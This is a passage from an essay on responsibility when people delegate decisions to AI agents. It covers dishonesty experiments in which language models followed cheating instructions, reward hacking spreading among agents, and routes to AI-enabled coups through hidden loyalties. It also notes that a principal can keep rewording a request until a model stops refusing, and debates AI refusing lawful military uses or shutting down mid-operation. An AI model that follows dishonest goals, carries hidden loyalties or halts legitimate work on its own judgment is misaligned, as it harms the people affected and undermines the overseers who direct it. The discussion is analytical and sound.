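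Participants decided how to divide the $10. ChatGPT only told the other player the code needed to collect the payment, so its role was like that of a courier delivering the money. Yet some participants attributed responsibility to ChatGPT, and the more they did so, the more likely they were to use it, which suggests that even a very weak excuse can appeal to someone who wants one.

Economists had already found that people use human delegates in a similar way. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People tended to hire the agents who shared the least. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose a delegate by its record of past die reports,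 people preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much delegation reduces blame. In their game, the first player could divide 20 points equally among four players, or give 9 each to themselves and the second player and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose the division. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unequal division could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

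First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, first players lost only 1.31 points and second players lost 3.96. First players took advantage of this, and 56 percent delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 percent when it was not.

In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that would choose the unfair division 40 percent of the time. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that division directly. A die cannot deserve blame, so this is perhaps the closest older parallel to delegating to an AI. The result suggests that people still punish the principal less when there is nobody else to blame, but that the reduction is much smaller than when a human made the choice. The studies that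 Hüholt and Szech review give mixed results on how people judge someone who delegates to a machine. In one, people punished the principal less after a bad outcome if the delegate was a machine. In another, they gave the principal less credit for delegating to a machine than to a person.

To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each player's responsibility by how much their action raised the probability of the unfair division. In the main version of the game, that probability started at 39 percent. It rose to 40 percent when the first player delegated and to 100 percent when the second player chose the unfair division. The first player caused 1 of the 61 percentage points of increase and therefore bears about 2 percent of the responsibility by this measure.

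This measure predicted punishment better than its rivals, but it is a poor guide to who deserves blame. It compares the first player's choice with what players do on average, even though the first player could have chosen the fair division and reduced the chance of an unfair one to zero. Similarly, a director whose AI agent is no harsher than the typical office's has still exposed families to a risk that better instructions might have removed.

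The older experiments show that people avoided responsibility through delegates long before AI, as the continuity view predicts. The clearest difference in the newer experiments is that human delegates often resisted dishonest instructions that the language models followed. Not all human delegates resist, however, since Hamman and colleagues' agents could win work by being selfish. Delegating to a machine also doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss, and they cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. One possible reason is that these participants did better if their whole group succeeded, so using a good delegate didn't mean cheating anyone.

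### What a few cents can show

Cheating at dice in these experiments earned at most 25 cents. The experiments cannot show whether people would be more willing to lie with more at stake, such as a promotion, or less willing, for example if the lie put a family's food money at risk. Participants were also mostly strangers to one another with no job or reputation to lose, whereas an official may have to face an auditor or a colleague.

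Köbis and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They tried to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but people who do paid surveys may view cheating a researcher differently from other people. In the tax game, the team excluded 257 of the 993 people who wrote instructions because their instructions made no sense. Before writing anything, participants watched videos that included examples of cheating, which may have made cheating seem acceptable. They saw such videos whether they were reporting for themselves or delegating, so the videos should affect the overall amount of cheating more than the differences between conditions.

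The die task predicts some real behaviour, such as dodging fares on public transport. It is reasonable to conclude that the way people give instructions can affect how much dishonesty they ask for. But it doesn't follow that 85 percent of managers would cheat if their software let them set a goal.

### When a vague goal is no excuse

Philosophers distinguish between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. People intend their goals and the means they choose to reach them. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees that it will hurt but does not intend the pain, because the treatment would work just as well if the patient felt nothing. Many philosophers think causing a harm intentionally is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect.

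In the die task, the rolls were worth 35 cents, and the only way to earn more was to report some of them falsely. A participant who understood this and chose "maximize profit" therefore intended false reports, even without deciding which rolls to misreport, and in effect lied through the program. Someone who says "get me a bike from that locked shed, I don't care how" intends a theft in much the same way.

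"Reduce overpayments" is different because there are honest ways to do it, and wrongly stopping an eligible family's money does not reduce overpayments at all. If the director wanted only to recover money that people were not entitled to, the harm to the family was at most a foreseen side effect. But if the director's real aim was to spend less, every wrongly stopped payment helped, and the harm looks much more like a means. One test is how the director would have reacted if the agent had left eligible families alone and saved only half as much. If the director would have called that a failure, reducing overpayments was not the only goal.

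Many principals do not exactly want a dishonest method, but they suspect that the delegate may use one and would rather not know. Lawyers call this *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

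By this standard, giving an AI agent a vague goal is not enough for wilful blindness. A director who never thought about how the agent would save money may be negligent, but has not avoided finding out. A director who notices suspiciously large savings and tells staff not to send up the case files meets both conditions. So does one who keeps the instruction vague to avoid having to ask what the agent does, since the vagueness is then a step taken to avoid knowing.

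Philosophers disagree about whether wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge. The answer probably depends on what the person would have done had they known. If the director would have stopped the agent on learning what it was doing, avoiding the truth was cowardly, but the director was not willing to take families' money. If the director would have let the agent continue, the ignorance makes very little moral difference, since it only spared the director the discomfort of knowing.

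It can be hard to prove what a user wanted an AI to do. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Rahwan points out that a log may record the instruction "maximize my profit" but not whether the user meant it innocently or as a hint to cheat. A dishonest result doesn't prove that the user wanted cheating either, because AI agents sometimes cheat when nobody wants them to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers planted one cheating agent in networks of 256, and some of the other agents cheated before any of their neighbours had.

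In the experiments with warnings, the most effective warning was a single sentence in the user's own instructions that banned a specific kind of cheating. Köbis and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because cheats will leave the sentence out. But an honest principal has no reason to refuse it, so a refusal can be useful evidence of what the principal wanted. If the software asked the director whether to add "never stop a payment before contacting the family", and the director declined without a good explanation, it would be much harder to believe that the director had never wanted such payments stopped. Forgetting to add the sentence would be much weaker evidence.

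What principals do after the first bad results also shows what they are willing to accept. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its branch staff demanding sales targets, and staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. Top managers in the branch division knew about such practices as early as 2002, according to the US Justice Department, but the pressure to sell continued for years. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations. When the managers first set the targets, they could perhaps have said that they expected honest sales, but not once they knew how staff were meeting them. Similarly, the benefits director may not have intended or even expected the first family's loss, but repeating the order unchanged after learning of it would mean accepting that more families would lose money.

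## The judgment of the human who is no longer there

An official who receives a harmful order for the second time may object to it, work slowly or find reasons to leave particular families alone. If an AI agent does her job, these things happen only if the agent does them. Whether that is a moral loss depends on whose judgment the agent has replaced.

*Counterfactual judgment* is what a human would have decided in a particular case. That human could be someone in the delegate's place or the principal. In the benefits office, their judgments may agree. An official who read the file might have noticed that the mother's large "wage" appeared only once, and the director, shown the same page, would have kept paying her. The judgments may differ at the fuel store, where a soldier might have waited for the man to walk past, but the commander, who wants the fuel gone before a convoy arrives, would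 have told the soldier to fire.

If we want delegates to carry out their principals' wishes, it matters what the principal would have decided. It also matters what a human delegate would have done if we want someone between the principal and the action who might not carry out those wishes.

### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, was supposed to pass such warnings up to leaders who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for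 missiles.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have recognised the alarm as false. But he later said that he had been far from certain that it was false, and that his colleagues, who unlike him had a purely military education, would probably have passed the warning on. If so, replacing Petrov with the next officer on the rota might have made as much difference as replacing him with a machine. There are often several possible answers to what "a human" would have done, with different probabilities.

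A program that forwarded every alarm would have forwarded this one. A better program might have waited for radar confirmation, but only if its designers had expected this kind of false alarm, and the satellite's designers evidently had not allowed for the clouds. Petrov only had to notice that attacking with five missiles made no sense as a war plan. This is a good reason to keep someone with general knowledge wherever a system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The argument is weaker against current AI agents than against the computers of 1983, since an AI agent might also flag such an attack as odd.

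Human judgment can fail even with much better evidence than Petrov had. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported seeing them. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. He still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat. He thinks a soldier can judge what someone intends, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb, while AI can only compare patterns.

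His own story does not support that claim. No human caught the mistake, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have caught it. The story better supports a point about responsibility, because he told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and a drone could not have done that in any sense that mattered to the wounded men.

### The soldier who does not fire

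In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that the ability to do otherwise is a valuable part of human agency, and that autonomous weapons remove it at the moment of killing. A soldier with an enemy in his sights can still decide not to shoot, even when the laws of war permit it, perhaps because he feels pity or has had enough of killing. Once a commander activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever fits its criteria. This argument does not require humans to judge better than machines.

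George Orwell described using this ability in the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot this man, partly because he saw him as a fellow creature. He admitted that he was also a poor shot. The laws of war did not protect the running man, so a weapon that followed them perfectly could have killed him.

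Artillery poses a problem for Leveringhaus's argument. A gunner miles away never sees the trousers, and cannot call back a shell after firing it. If it were always wrong to kill without a last chance to decline, most shelling would be wrong. The argument works better as a matter of degree. Its force seems to depend on how long before the death a human could last have declined, and how much someone on the spot could have learned in the meantime. Little changes during a shell's flight, but a drone that searches a town for an hour may come across a school outing or a white flag, and no human can respond to either. In the benefits office, months may pass between the director's order and the stopped payment.

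Engineers could build a weapon that spares people who surrender, or even people who are half dressed. Such a weapon would also spare the man in the trench, so anyone who values mercy for its results should be satisfied. Others think mercy must be something the soldier could have withheld from this particular man, and they will see the weapon as following another rule. That view is easier to hold about a man's death than about a benefit payment, because most families would rather have a right to the money than depend on an official's mercy.

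### Whose reasons a system responds to

The standard of *meaningful human control* deals more directly with what the principal would have decided. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can take moral responsibility for it.

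According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The director's reason for stopping a payment should be that the family is not entitled to it. If we change whether a family is entitled but leave the mismatch between its declared income and the payroll records, the agent still stops the payment. If we remove the mismatch but leave the entitlement unchanged, the agent pays. So the agent tracks the mismatch, not the entitlement. The office could easily miss this, because families with mismatched records are often not entitled to the money.

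A system may track narrow, immediate reasons well and still miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues borrow the philosopher Giulio Mecacci's example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They call such plans and commitments *distal* reasons, and argue that someone using an AI agent has to write them down beforehand.

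Tracing can fail even when tracking succeeds. If the purchasing department bought the agent and nobody on the staff realises that it can stop payments, nobody is properly placed to answer for it, however well it behaves. Neither condition requires a human to look at each case, so a well-designed system could be under meaningful human control while it works alone, whereas an office where people approve every case without examining it might not be.

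A drone that perfectly tracked the reasons of a commander who wanted to massacre a town would carry out the massacre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the commander's reasons are not the relevant ones, because their standard is moral. But a system that responded to the right reasons would have to disobey its commander. Making a delegate faithful to its principal is a different aim from protecting people from that principal, and a human delegate who sometimes refuses serves only the second aim.

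### Power that needs cooperation

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. Rulers who do get cooperation need it from many people. In its last year, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time and relied on more than 170,000 informers, in a country of roughly 16 million.

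Anthropic makes this history part of the case for letting AI refuse some orders. Its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the company wants its AI models to behave and why, observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to implement policies. If AI can do that work, those people can no longer stop a power grab by refusing. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a plan requires and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. (Thompson's problem of many hands is a different idea, about whom to blame afterwards.)

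Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger at greater length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly make a system loyal to themselves, and that loyalty might survive when the army adopts the system. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking. They recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

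This is a forecast about systems more capable than the ones armies rely on today. A ruler with obedient software would still need people to repair vehicles and guard buildings, but if AI replaces the officials and soldiers most likely to refuse, those who remain may not be enough to stop a coup.

### Twenty people and twenty copies

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The probability that at least one refuses is

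1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or about 88 percent. Now replace them with 20 copies of one AI model that all refuse or all comply. If the model has the same 10 percent chance of refusing, the probability that anyone refuses falls to 10 percent. If its developer trains it to refuse such orders 95 percent of the time, the probability is 95 percent, which is better than with the people.

These figures assume that one refusal is enough to stop the order. The table shows what happens if it takes more.

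| Refusals needed | 20 people, 10% each | 20 copies, 10% together | 20 copies, 95% together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 10% | 95% |

Identical copies of a model are a poor substitute for people when one official's refusal can block the plan, for example because only she can release the money. When blocking it would require many people to refuse, even an unreliable model may do better than independent people, because if one copy refuses, they all do.

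People do not decide independently. Soldiers watch what others do, so one refusal may lead to twenty, or everyone may wait for somebody else to go first. Copies of a model are not perfectly alike in practice, since each may see a different part of the plan. A principal can exploit this by giving every copy a task that looks harmless. Officials can also fail to recognise what they are part of, but they may find out by talking to one another.

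The principal may also get more than one attempt. An official who refuses can warn her colleagues or a newspaper, which makes asking risky. A model that refuses may have no memory of it in the next conversation, so the principal can try other wordings. If each wording had an independent 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is about 64 percent. Someone who controls the model outright could retrain it to stop refusing. A high refusal rate in tests is therefore valuable mainly if the person giving the orders cannot keep trying or alter the model.

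### Whether people refuse

In practice, people often obey. Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) is the best-known evidence. An experimenter at Yale told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was working for Milgram. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

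Later research makes this result look less bleak. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 versions of the experiment in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and found that about 44 percent of participants continued to the end. Perry and other colleagues reanalysed a questionnaire from the original study in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). Participants who believed the man was really in pain were more likely to stop, so some of those who obeyed may have done so because they didn't believe he was. In one version of the experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants then continued to the end.

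Even at the rate Milgram originally found, refusal could work as a check. If each of 20 people had a 35 percent chance of stopping, at least one almost certainly would. But one is often not enough. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The commander told his roughly 500 men that the older ones could step out if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen men did, and others dropped out during the day. The battalion still murdered about 1,500 people.

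People with discretion also do harm that nobody ordered. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed American local election officials, who were less likely to answer when the sender had a Latino name. Replacing these people with a machine could remove some of their prejudice and cruelty, if the machine had not learned the same habits from their records.

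An institution can try to keep human refusals without the other effects of human judgment by letting a person stop an action but not start one. A soldier who can only call off a drone's attack cannot use the drone for revenge. But prejudice can still affect whom he spares, just as an official who can only restore payments may restore them mainly to families she likes.

Developers can also train AI to refuse. Older models followed dishonest instructions more readily than people did, but this is not a fixed feature of machines. Leveringhaus could reply that a trained refusal is no more a free choice than a programmed one. He may be right, but an order to carry out a coup only has to fail reliably, whether or not the refusal is freely chosen. Machines that refuse can therefore satisfy people who want refusal as a political check, but not those who value it as an exercise of human conscience.

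### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over what the US military may do with Claude raised these questions outside philosophy. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

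Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI is not reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight, they cannot be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, which once took something like East Germany's large network of informers.

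The Pentagon argued that military decisions belong to the elected president and the people he appoints, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, told the court that Anthropic had proposed having the military call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war.

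On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over whether he could. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

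A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. Only one of the two designations still stood at the start of December. The Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move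 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Claude did not refuse an order in this case. The two limits were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or of seeing how the military used the model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the constitution's comparison between Claude and a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters does not apply to the version that Anthropic supplies to the military.

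Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, but they generally have to obey lawful ones, even distasteful ones. If Claude is like a soldier, then a demand for "all lawful uses" holds it to the same standard as troops, and is compatible with training it to refuse a coup. If Anthropic is like a contractor, it may turn down lawful work for almost any reason, and the customer usually responds by hiring somebody else. The Pentagon had a strong case for doing that, but a much weaker one for treating the refusal itself as a threat to national security, especially since it had accepted the same two limits for more than a year.

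The appeals court's worry about sudden shutdowns is reasonable for any delegate that can refuse. A drone that stopped defending a convoy during an ambush could get the convoy killed. Anthropic gives similar advice in the constitution, comparing Claude to a surgeon who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. But some orders become unlawful only after the action has begun, as when the enemy surrenders, and a delegate that could refuse only at the start would then be unable to stop.

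### Who decides what an AI refuses

No one chose Petrov's conscience for him or coordinated it with other officers' consciences. If an AI is to refuse orders, someone has to decide which ones, and the decision applies to every copy. Whoever makes that decision could gain the kind of power that refusal is supposed to check.

Developers mostly decide at present. Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy partly by whether someone gains power through a fair and open process and remains answerable to courts, elections and the press. It also wants Claude to be more hesitant than a human would be on discovering wrongdoing, because Claude often knows little of the background, may be the target of deception, and can repeat a mistake across many conversations. Claude should normally raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action by itself. These instructions are sensible, but voters did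 not choose the people who wrote them. Outsiders can rely on an instruction to refuse even Anthropic only to the extent that they can check that the company has not trained Claude to do something else.

Letting the government decide has the opposite problem. Hegseth's argument about unelected executives is strong for ordinary military choices, such as which bridge to attack, but weak for a coup, where the person giving the orders may be the official whom the refusal is meant to restrain. If AI had to do whatever the executive branch considers lawful, nobody would be left to refuse when the executive branch is wrong about the law.

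Legislatures are better placed to decide, because they can debate the rule in public and bind both the government and its suppliers. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, argues that company contracts cannot replace such rules. The Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously, for instance, is internal policy, not statute. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause and reportedly negotiated its own safeguards, but did so privately and without Congress. Legislators could require military AI to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers must, and let independent inspectors test whether it does. But they would probably act slowly, and a legislature that supported the coup would not help prevent it.

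Having several developers helps less than it might seem to. Any of the 20 officials needed for a plan can hinder it, but a principal who needs only one AI system can go to whichever supplier agrees. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal can still warn the public, as Anthropic's did, but it stops the plan only if the other companies also refuse or the law forbids them to help.

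The same temptation exists in smaller offices. Suppose the benefits director first gave the order to experienced staff, who refused to stop anyone's money before writing to the family. The director then bought an AI agent that would. The family loses the same month's food money as before. But the director had learned from the staff's refusal that people who knew the work thought the method was wrong, and is therefore more to blame for buying an agent that would not object than someone who had never heard the objection.

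## What scale adds

An official who agrees to stop payments without writing first can get through only about forty files a week, while an AI agent might get through forty thousand in a night. A stopped payment does a family the same damage either way, and for many acts, scale adds harm without changing the character of each act. But a principal who decides once about forty thousand cases has done something different from an official who decides about one. And a refusal that would be trivial by itself can be serious if everyone else refuses the same person.

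### One harm in ten thousand

Suppose each action an agent takes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming someone, and the actions are independent. If p is the chance of harm in one action and n is the number of actions, the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every action turns out harmless. For 10,000 actions, this comes to about 63 percent. For forty thousand, a single night's work, it is about 98 percent.

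An official with the same error rate would need about five years to make 10,000 decisions, and she can reasonably treat the risk of error in the file in front of her as negligible. The director cannot reason this way about the agent, because the director chose the whole run of decisions at once. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit named ignoring very small chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". If each of a nuclear reactor's many parts had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, engineers who ignored such chances would fairly soon cause one.

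Deployment can be permissible even when it is nearly certain to cause some harm. A city that runs buses for long enough will injure a pedestrian, and it has to justify the service by its benefits and precautions, not by the safety of each journey. Large offices have always faced near-certain harm, as the continuity view predicts, since fifty officials make 10,000 decisions in five weeks. With AI agents, a small firm or one person with a subscription can now take on a risk of this size without hiring anybody.

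### When the mistakes come together

The 63 percent figure depends on the actions being independent. If all 10,000 went right or wrong together, the chance of any harm would be only 1 in 10,000, but a failure would cause 10,000 harms at once. *Correlated error* means mistakes that tend to occur together because the decisions share one source, such as a single model or rule.

Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between mistakes in any two decisions. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If an agent makes n decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is np whatever ρ is. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is

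np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent decisions. The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs of decisions. Each decision forms a pair with n − 1 others, so even a weak correlation matters a great deal when n is large.

Suppose the benefits office's agent makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 2 percent wrong on average, which is 2,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 44, so nearly every month will have between 1,900 and 2,100 mistakes. If the correlation ρ between errors on any two decisions is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 4,400.

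There can't be fewer than zero mistakes, so a spread that wide means many good months and a few terrible ones. For example, the agent might make no mistakes in five months out of six and 12,000 in the sixth, after a faulty update. That pattern also averages 2,000 a month, and its ρ is about 0.1.

If staff can correct 2,500 cases a month, they can keep up with 2,000 scattered mistakes, and nobody waits much longer than a month. After the faulty update, the last family waits nearly five months, and the local food banks have to feed thousands of people at once. Correlated mistakes can also hit the same families repeatedly. If each family independently had a 2 percent chance of a mistake each month, the chance that a particular family would lose its payment three months running would be 8 in a million. But if the agent misreads irregular pay, the same families may lose their payments every month.

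### Shut out everywhere

A family that the benefits office wrongly turns away has no other office to try, while job applicants usually have other employers. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that having other options matters more than whether any one employer's rule makes sense. They think an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but does not wrong the people it excludes, because employers do not owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, but because it is discriminatory, not because it is arbitrary.

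Suppose most employers buy the same screening software, which has learned to favour purple shoelaces. People with white ones can no longer find work in their field. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that helps employers may not justify such wide exclusion. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this pattern *outcome homogenization*, meaning that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers.

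Here repetition does change the moral character of each act. A rejection that would have wronged nobody on its own becomes part of a serious wrong because of what other employers do. It is hard to say which employer is to blame, since each one's use of the software would have been harmless alone.

Creel and Hellman therefore propose breaking up monopolies and having the software choose at random among equally accurate models. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model misses only Juan, and another misses only Alice. If every firm uses the first, Juan never gets an interview, but choosing between the two at random gives both of them a chance without reducing accuracy. Equally accurate models that make different mistakes exist for many tasks, although ordinary training often fails to produce a varied set, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Randomising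 creates no new jobs, so if Juan gets one, somebody else may lose out. Still, it is probably better for ten people to be rejected once each than for one person to be rejected ten times.

The argument applies differently to the benefits office. Creel and Hellman discuss fields such as hiring and lending, where the decision-maker can largely set its own criteria. But the law tells the benefits office whom to pay, so the office wrongs an eligible family the first time it turns them away.

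### A better algorithm and a worse result

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the firms that use it, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

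A simplified example shows how the loss arises. Two firms take turns hiring one applicant each from a pool of eleven, in which one applicant is excellent and the other ten are equally mediocre. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 75 percent of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to be in any of the ten lower places. If both firms use their own evaluators, the second firm often picks her when the first has missed her, and one of them hires her about 84 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm uses the same ranking that led the first to miss her, and one of them hires her only 77.5 percent of the time.

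Yet neither firm gains by going back to its own evaluator while its competitor keeps the algorithm, because switching would lower its chance of hiring her from 38.8 to 37.6 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the rankings meet two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that traps the firms in this way. A much more accurate algorithm may not trap them. In the example, one that was right 90 percent of the time would leave both firms better off.

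The loss also has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing their own rankings get at least half the total value that the best choice of rankings would give them. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who wrote the earlier paper.) The proof assumes that rankings are more likely than not to put any two applicants in the right order. Kleinberg and his coauthors find the result reassuring, but losing up to half is a lot, and the total measures only how good the hired people are, not the harm to someone like Juan.

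### How alike the models are

Firms could avoid sharing a list by buying from different developers if those developers' models made different mistakes, but the models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

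The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good human recruiters would all have rejected them too. Correlation also helped some applicants. When all the firms shared one model, successful applicants ended up at firms they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

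*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by having them forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research had found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since any two sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same small model and 0.40 between different ones. At 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, so letting them vote adds little.

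Newer models also get the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models had implied. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. If the result holds up, a second opinion from another company's model will be least useful on some of the problems the first model gets wrong.

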